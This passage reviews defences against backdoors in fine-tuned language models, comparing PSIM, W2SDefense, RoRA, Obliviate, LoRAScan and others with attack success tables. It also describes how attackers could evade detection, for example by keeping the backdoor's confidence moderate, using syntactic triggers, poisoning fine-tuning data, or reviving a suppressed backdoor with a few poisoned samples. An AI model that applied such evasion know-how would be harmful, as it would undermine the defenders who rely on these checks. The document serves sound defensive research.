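Whether PSIM is worth using depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose a deployed classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 contain the trigger, and PSIM performs as it did for BERT with BadNet and LoRA. The ASR is 7.92%, so PSIM catches about 92 of the 100 triggered inputs. Clean accuracy falls by 1.98 points, so among the 99,900 clean inputs the users lose about 1,980 correct answers. The share of rejections that are real attacks is therefore at most

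$$\frac{92}{92 + 1{,}980} \approx 4\%.$$

The true share is a little lower because the detector also rejects some clean inputs that the victim model would have got wrong. A reviewer would have to read more than 2,000 rejected texts to find 92 attacks. Without a review, about 2,000 ordinary users would get no answer.

With the same detector and more attacks, the result looks very different:

| Triggered inputs per 100,000 | Attacks caught | Correct clean answers lost | Largest possible share of real attacks among rejections |
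|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 921 | 1,960 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 9,208 | 1,782 | 84% |

A more accurate detector also raises the share of rejections that are real attacks. For RoBERTa with BadNet, PSIM stopped every attack and lowered the LoRA victim's clean accuracy by 0.05 points. With 100 triggered inputs among about 100,000 clean ones, it would catch all 100 attacks and lose about 50 correct answers, so at most two thirds of the rejections would be real attacks. But 0.05 points is about one sentence in the SST-2 test set, which makes this estimate unreliable.

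The harm done by a missed attack matters too. Losing 1,980 correct answers might be justified if each attack does serious damage, but it would make no sense for a film-review classifier.

### Conditions under which PSIM is likely to fail

Zhao and colleagues state three limitations. They call for comparisons with newer attacks and defences, tests on much larger models such as GPT-3, PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and a better way to choose γ than setting it by hand. PSIM's design implies further limits, most of which their experiments don't test.

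Triggers that resemble ordinary text are a problem for PSIM. Qi and colleagues considered twenty common sentence patterns and used the one that was rarest in the training set as their trigger. For example, their paraphrasing model turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". If the defender's own data contain such sentences, the random labels train the detector to give low confidence on a structure that should produce high confidence. If its confidence stays high anyway, it rejects innocent sentences with the same structure. A defender can look for these false rejections by reading the clean validation texts that the detector rejects and checking whether they share a pattern, but this doesn't reveal missed attacks. ONION isn't a dependable fallback, because in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) some attacks on language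 models still had an ASR of 98–100% after ONION was applied.

PSIM also assumes that the fine-tuning data are clean. If an attacker has added triggered examples with the target label, training on them strengthens the victim model's backdoor. The detector trains on the same texts with random labels, so it learns that the trigger doesn't predict the label. It would still look healthy to the defender, with confidence near $1/L$ on clean inputs and few rejections, but it would let triggered inputs through. Very few examples might be enough. In image classification, *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached an ASR of 95.72% by altering 20 correctly labelled training images.

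PSIM requires the defender to copy the model and train it, so a user who can only send text to a hosted model and read its answers can't run it. A hosted service that lets customers fine-tune the model and returns class probabilities might be enough in principle. ONION doesn't need access to the weights because it examines only the input.

PSIM is harder to apply to open-ended generation, which has no short list of classes whose labels the defender could randomise. Zhao and colleagues say that their formulation extends to other language tasks, but all their experiments are on classification, including those with LLaMA and Vicuna. A chatbot's confidence in the next word is also often high on harmless text. After "the United States of", for example, almost any language model gives "America" a probability close to 1. A fixed threshold on that confidence would therefore flag a lot of harmless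 text. One could train a copy on mismatched answers and measure its confidence over a whole response, but that would be a different detector and would need its own tests.

Lastly, an attacker who knows about PSIM could try to evade it by keeping the backdoor's confidence moderate. In a two-class task, the model predicts the target label whenever that label's probability is above 50%, and PSIM with γ = 0.7 accepts any input with a confidence of up to 70%. The attacker could therefore train the model during poisoning to give triggered inputs the target label with a probability of, say, 60% instead of nearly 100%. PSIM relies on the very high confidence that ordinary training produces, but an attack doesn't need it. The drawback for the attacker is that the victim's own fine-tuning could more easily undo a weaker link to the target label. Zhao and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't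 try to evade the detector, so how well this approach would work is unknown.

Clean validation data would not reveal such an attack. A defender can get some evidence by planting a known backdoor in a trusted model of the same type, building a PSIM detector from it and counting the triggered inputs that get through. Ideally, the test would include a syntactic trigger and one that produces only moderate confidence, since a good result with the trigger "mn" is little evidence that the detector catches either.

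## Choosing between PSIM and other backdoor defences

The right defence depends on where the backdoor might be and what should happen to a triggered input. PSIM suits a user who suspects the base model and can accept refusing some inputs. It leaves the backdoor in place, and whoever sent a rejected input gets no answer. A repair changes the model so that it should answer correctly even when the trigger is present. A user who trusts the base model but downloads an adapter (a small file of trained PEFT weights) needs to vet the adapter or screen its inputs.

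### Repair with a clean model: Fine-mixing and W2SDefense

Fine-mixing, a method from 2022, combines the suspect weights with clean pretrained weights and then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. The clean weights dilute the backdoor, and the fine-tuning restores task performance that the mixing damaged. In the PSIM paper's test on Vicuna-7B with BadNet and LoRA, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 43.12%, against 5.39% for PSIM. LoRA may be part of the reason, since it can't overwrite what remains of the backdoor in the mixed weights. Fine-mixing also requires clean weights for the same architecture. A user who has those could fine-tune them instead, unless they need something that only the suspect model has learned.

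W2SDefense needs only a small clean model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, fully fine-tune a clean BERT with 110 million parameters on the real task. This BERT then acts as the teacher for a poisoned model more than 60 times its size, which they train with LoRA on clean data to minimise

$$a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}.$$

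The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second measures how far the large model's output probabilities are from the teacher's. The third is the squared distance between the two models' final hidden states, the vectors from which they make their predictions. An extra linear layer gives the teacher's vectors the same dimension as the large model's. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ balance the three terms.

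The feature term accounts for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). With InSent on SST-2, training LLaMA3-8B on the task loss alone left an ASR of 99.89%. Adding the output term reduced it only to 84.27%, while adding the feature term reduced it to 5.39%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the feature term alone left an ASR of 32.56%, and all three terms together left 10.89%.

The same paper re-tests PSIM on SST-2 with BadNet. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent:

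| Model | LoRA alone | PSIM | W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.78 / 96.05 | 15.18 / 95.35 | 2.20 / 95.83 |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.78 / 95.72 | 7.59 / 95.13 | 6.27 / 96.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.85 / 96.10 | 0.66 / 95.73 | 7.04 / 96.32 |

W2SDefense is clearly better on LLaMA3, and PSIM is clearly better on Qwen. As with ONION, much of the 6.27% that W2SDefense leaves on Vicuna could be ordinary error, while PSIM can reach zero by refusing to answer. This comparison extends the evidence to newer models, but it is not an independent check of PSIM because the two papers share a first author, Shuai Zhao.

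Zhao, Wu and colleagues criticise PSIM because fine-tuning the poisoned model several times takes more computing. The criticism is fair, but the difference in training is modest. PSIM needs two PEFT runs on the large model, while W2SDefense needs one, plus full fine-tuning of the small teacher. W2SDefense saves more computing after deployment, because the repaired model doesn't need PSIM's second prediction for each accepted input.

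W2SDefense trains more parameters than "parameter-efficient" suggests, because its LoRA updates have rank 512. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is a quarter as many parameters as the matrix contains. It is also less effective on AG's News, where 46.80% of SynAttack inputs and 32.80% of InSent inputs still triggered the backdoor in Vicuna. Its main advantage over PSIM is that it extends to text generation. On a summarisation task with a rare-word trigger, it cut Qwen's ASR from 95.62% to 0.19%.

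### RoRA and the strength of LoRA updates

RoRA, which Luong and Chen published in January 2026, needs neither a detector nor a clean teacher. Luong and Chen attribute the backdoor's survival to LoRA's weak and poorly directed updates rather than its low rank, so RoRA changes LoRA to correct those updates.

Their mathematics treats the model as one linear classifier with poisoned weights $W_{\text{pre}}$. The user adds a LoRA update $\Delta W$, multiplied by a scaling factor $s$:

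$$W' = W_{\text{pre}} + s\,\Delta W.$$

On a triggered input, the poisoned weights favour the target label, and the update should favour the true one. Increasing $s$ gives the update more influence. The true label scores higher than the target once $s$ exceeds

$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ is the largest singular value of $W_{\text{pre}}$, which is the most that matrix can stretch an input vector, and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ is the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. The backdoor strength $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, between 0 and 1, is how far the poisoned weights favour the target label on a triggered input, as a fraction of the most that weights with largest singular value $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ could. On the corresponding scale for the update $\Delta W$, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is how strongly the update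 favours the true label on the clean version of the input, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is the most the trigger can change this. The result holds only if the effective alignment, $\rho_{\text{eff}} = \rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}$, is positive.

Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor's strength is at least $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but their published proof requires it to be at most $\rho_{\text{bd}}$. The threshold is correct if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the actual strength, as defined here, or any upper bound on it.

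Suppose $\sigma_{\text{pre}} = 10$, $\sigma_{\Delta} = 0.5$, $\rho_{\text{bd}} = 0.8$, $\rho_{\text{cl}} = 0.5$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}} = 0.1$. These invented values give

$$s^{*} = \frac{0.8}{0.4} \times \frac{10}{0.5} = 40.$$

Luong and Chen's LoRA setting for BERT and RoBERTa is $s = 2$, which would be far too small. Better alignment lowers the threshold, which falls to about 18 with $\rho_{\text{cl}} = 0.95$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}} = 0.05$.

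Luong and Chen found that the largest singular value of the LoRA update in BERT and RoBERTa was far below that of the pretrained weights across the layers. They think this is partly because the poisoned model can already do much of the task, so LoRA has little to learn. Poisoned BERT scored about 76% on SST-2 before any fine-tuning. Prior ability can't explain why LLaMA kept its whole BadNet backdoor after LoRA, because it scored about 51% before fine-tuning, no better than guessing.

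Luong and Chen tested the threshold more directly by increasing $s$ after training in a LLaMA model with an ordinary LoRA update. The ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, which supports the threshold. Since the rank did not change, low rank alone can't explain why the backdoor had survived. At $s = 128$, however, clean accuracy also fell, so making the update larger is not enough.

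RoRA makes three changes:

1. During training, it applies dropout to the pretrained weights, usually at a rate of 10%. The LoRA update then has to learn more of the task itself, which should raise $\rho_{\text{cl}}$.
2. It penalises overlap between the update and the pretrained weights, to lower $\rho_{\text{tr}}$. If $\Delta W = AB$, and $U$ and $V$ hold the left and right singular vectors of $W_{\text{pre}}$, the penalty is $\lambda(\|U^{\top}A\|_F^2 + \|BV\|_F^2)$, usually with $\lambda = 10$.
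3. After training, it rescales the update in the top three layers by $s = \sigma_{\text{pre}}/\sigma_{\Delta}$, so that its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights.

In the invented example, the rescaling rule gives $s = 20$, which is below the original threshold of 40 but above the improved threshold of 18. This is why RoRA needs better alignment as well as greater strength. The penalty works as intended only if $U$ and $V$ contain just the leading directions. If they contained all the directions of a full-rank square matrix, the penalty would only shrink $A$ and $B$.

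Dropout seems to matter most. For LLaMA with InSent on SST-2, ASR was 12.76% with dropout alone, 98.35% with the overlap penalty alone, and 11.88% with the full method. The dropout rate needs care, though. With BadNet, LLaMA's ASR was 2.31% at the usual setting and 54.13% at a rate of 5%, and a defender without triggered inputs would not see this difference. Luong and Chen also report the best result from several runs, so a user who trains once should expect somewhat worse results.

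They left PSIM out of their comparison because it filters inputs before the model classifies them. The published figures still allow a rough comparison, since both papers use the same triggers and datasets. The table covers LoRA victims whose attacker had only a proxy dataset. It omits LLaMA because the RoRA paper's LLaMA rows mix that setting with the one where the attacker has the victim's own data. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent:

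| Model, attack and dataset | PSIM | RoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet, SST-2 | 7.92 / 90.02 | 7.48 / 92.46 |
| BERT, InSent, SST-2 | 17.82 / 86.34 | 10.45 / 91.65 |
| RoBERTa, BadNet, SST-2 | 0 / 95.66 | 6.49 / 95.99 |
| RoBERTa, InSent, SST-2 | 0.14 / 95.62 | 17.05 / 95.83 |
| BERT, BadNet, CoLA | 0 / 78.55 | 4.85 / 83.32 |
| BERT, InSent, CoLA | 0.18 / 71.03 | 60.06 / 81.88 |

On BERT, RoRA keeps 2 to 11 points more accuracy than PSIM. PSIM stops more attacks on RoBERTa and far more InSent attacks on CoLA. RoRA's 60.06% attack success rate there may include some correct answers, since the trigger itself can make a CoLA sentence unacceptable. RoRA makes each training step at most 17% longer and needs no second prediction afterwards. Luong and Chen didn't test RoRA on syntactic triggers.

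A user could put a PSIM detector in front of a model repaired with RoRA or W2SDefense, since PSIM doesn't depend on how the user trained the victim model. An attack would then have to get past both, but the user would still lose the clean inputs that PSIM rejects. The published tests compare these defences but don't combine them.

### Obliviate and backdoors with no particular task

Kim and colleagues, none of whom wrote the PSIM paper, tested PSIM against task-agnostic backdoors. An attacker who plants one doesn't know what the victim will use the model for, so the attacker has no target label to train towards. Two of the attacks, POR and NeuBA, make the model produce a fixed internal vector whenever a trigger word appears. The victim's classifier then assigns that vector to some class, regardless of the rest of the text. BadPre instead trains the model to predict wrong words when the trigger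 is present.

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base with three PEFT methods and three classification datasets. Kim and colleagues inserted each of six trigger words into every test text, and counted an attack as successful if any of the six versions turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. This is a harder test for a detector than the single trigger in the PSIM paper. With LoRA on SST-2, the ASR in per cent was:

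| Attack | No defence | ONION | PSIM | Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 100 | 52.22 | 56.22 | 9.04 |
| NeuBA | 100 | 67.92 | 99.77 | 8.99 |
| BadPre | 50.87 | 41.10 | 52.48 | 5.09 |

PSIM gave no useful protection against NeuBA or BadPre, even with thresholds chosen separately for each case. Its results against POR varied widely. It stopped every POR attack on SST-2 when the user trained with adapters or prefix-tuning (which adds trainable vectors at every layer), but 99.95% of attacks succeeded on AG's News with adapters. The per-trigger figures for LoRA on SST-2 imply that one of the six trigger words always got past PSIM and the other five almost never did.

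Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a confidence gap between clean and triggered inputs. An ordinary backdoor ties the trigger to a class, while these attacks only fix or disturb the model's internal vectors. Nothing in PSIM's random-label training would make the classifier confident about those vectors, so the outcome may depend on where a vector happens to fall. PSIM was still the most effective defence on BERT against UOR, an attack that learns its harmful vectors instead of fixing them in advance.

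Their own defence, Obliviate, repairs the model by adding two terms to the PEFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 \sum_p \|W_p\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_h \|a_h\|_2.$$

The first new term rewards larger weights $W_p$ in the PEFT layers, which gives them more influence relative to the poisoned base model. RoRA's rescaling has much the same purpose, and together the two results are further evidence that ordinary PEFT updates are too weak to displace a backdoor. The second term spreads out the attention scores $a_h$, which determine how much each word influences the output. With four words, the norm of these scores is 1 if all the attention is on one word and 0.5 if it is spread evenly. Spreading out the attention weakens the effect of trigger words, which tend to attract unusually high attention.

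Across the RoBERTa tests, Obliviate lowered the ASR by an average of 83.6 points and clean accuracy by 0.78 points. A modified POR attack designed to counter both terms reached an ASR of only 10.62% with LoRA. Obliviate is less effective against syntactic triggers. With LoRA on SST-2, it left an ASR of 34.00% for a syntactic backdoor, compared with 2.76% for a word trigger. The weight term also keeps lowering the loss as the weights grow, so the user has to limit the number of training passes.

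The evidence favours Obliviate for a classifier that must answer every input when the attacker may not have known the classifier's task. PSIM is more attractive when an attack would probably target that task and refusing an input does little harm.

### Malicious adapters

The defences described so far assume a poisoned base model. If the base model is clean and the adapter is malicious, the user can inspect the adapter before loading it. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the adapter's weights. For each attention head, it calculates the singular values of the adapter's update and summarises how concentrated they are. A simple classifier, trained on adapters labelled clean or backdoored, turns these summaries into a score.

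Pitzalis and colleagues measured the classifier's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. On AG's News adapters with an attack type absent from its training data, AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.989. It fell to 0.635 for one new attack on an instruction-following dataset, and to 0.263, worse than chance, for AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant also missing from the training data. They didn't test an attacker who shapes the weights to look clean.

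LoRAScan, from August 2026, is closer to PSIM because it keeps the adapter and rejects individual inputs. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the short vector that each LoRA module computes for every word or word fragment in a prompt. If $M$ is the largest size of this vector across the prompt and $\bar{a}$ the average size, the module's score is

$$M \log\!\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar{a}}\right),$$

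which is high when there is a large spike in one place. LoRAScan uses 40 clean prompts to find the 5% of modules whose scores vary least, and rejects a prompt if their average standardised score is unusually high.

In tests on 75 adapters for generative models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. A version that monitored every module caught only 81.24% of the attacks. LoRAScan needs no training. However, because it rejects 3.41% of clean inputs, most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare. It probably wouldn't find a backdoor in the base model, because it monitors only the adapter. Conversely, Obidov and colleagues found that Obliviate had almost no effect on malicious adapters, which it was not designed for.

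*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) is meant to restore safe behaviour while the model runs. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, with and without the adapter, and uses the difference to push the last eight layers back towards the trusted base model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Against backdoors that disable refusals, this cut the average attack success rate from 76.77% to 38.97% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 78.18% to 50.11% on Mistral-7B. Too many attacks still succeed for LoRA-Patch to be relied on alone.

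A low ASR after a repair may not last. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (November 2026), Fu and Gao retrained adapters on just five poisoned samples after earlier defences had suppressed their backdoors. Most returned to an ASR between 91.7% and 100% after one pass through the samples, and all reached 100% after two. The samples contained the attack, so this doesn't mean that clean retraining brings a backdoor back. A clean base model also reached 100% after two passes, but in the first pass the repaired adapters relearned the backdoor much faster than a new adapter learned it, which is evidence that something had remained. Fu and Gao included LoRA-Patch among the earlier defences, although it never changes the adapter's weights. They studied adapters, so their results don't directly cover base models repaired with W2SDefense or RoRA. Still, anyone who retrains a repaired model on outside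 data should test it again.

### Requirements and results

| Defence | Suspect part | What the user needs | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSIM | Base model | Clean labelled task data and two predictions per accepted input | Rejection of suspicious inputs |
| Fine-mixing | Base model | Clean task data and clean weights for the same architecture | A repaired model |
| W2SDefense | Base model | Clean task data and a small clean model | A repaired model |
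| RoRA | Base model | Clean labelled task data | A repaired model |
| Obliviate | Base model | Clean labelled task data | A repaired model |
| Z-PEFT | Adapter | Many adapters labelled clean or backdoored | A suspicion score for the whole adapter |
| LoRAScan | Adapter | A trusted base model and about 40 clean prompts | Rejection of suspicious inputs |
| LoRA-Patch | Adapter | A trusted base model, harmful and harmless prompts, and some task data | Partial suppression while the model runs |
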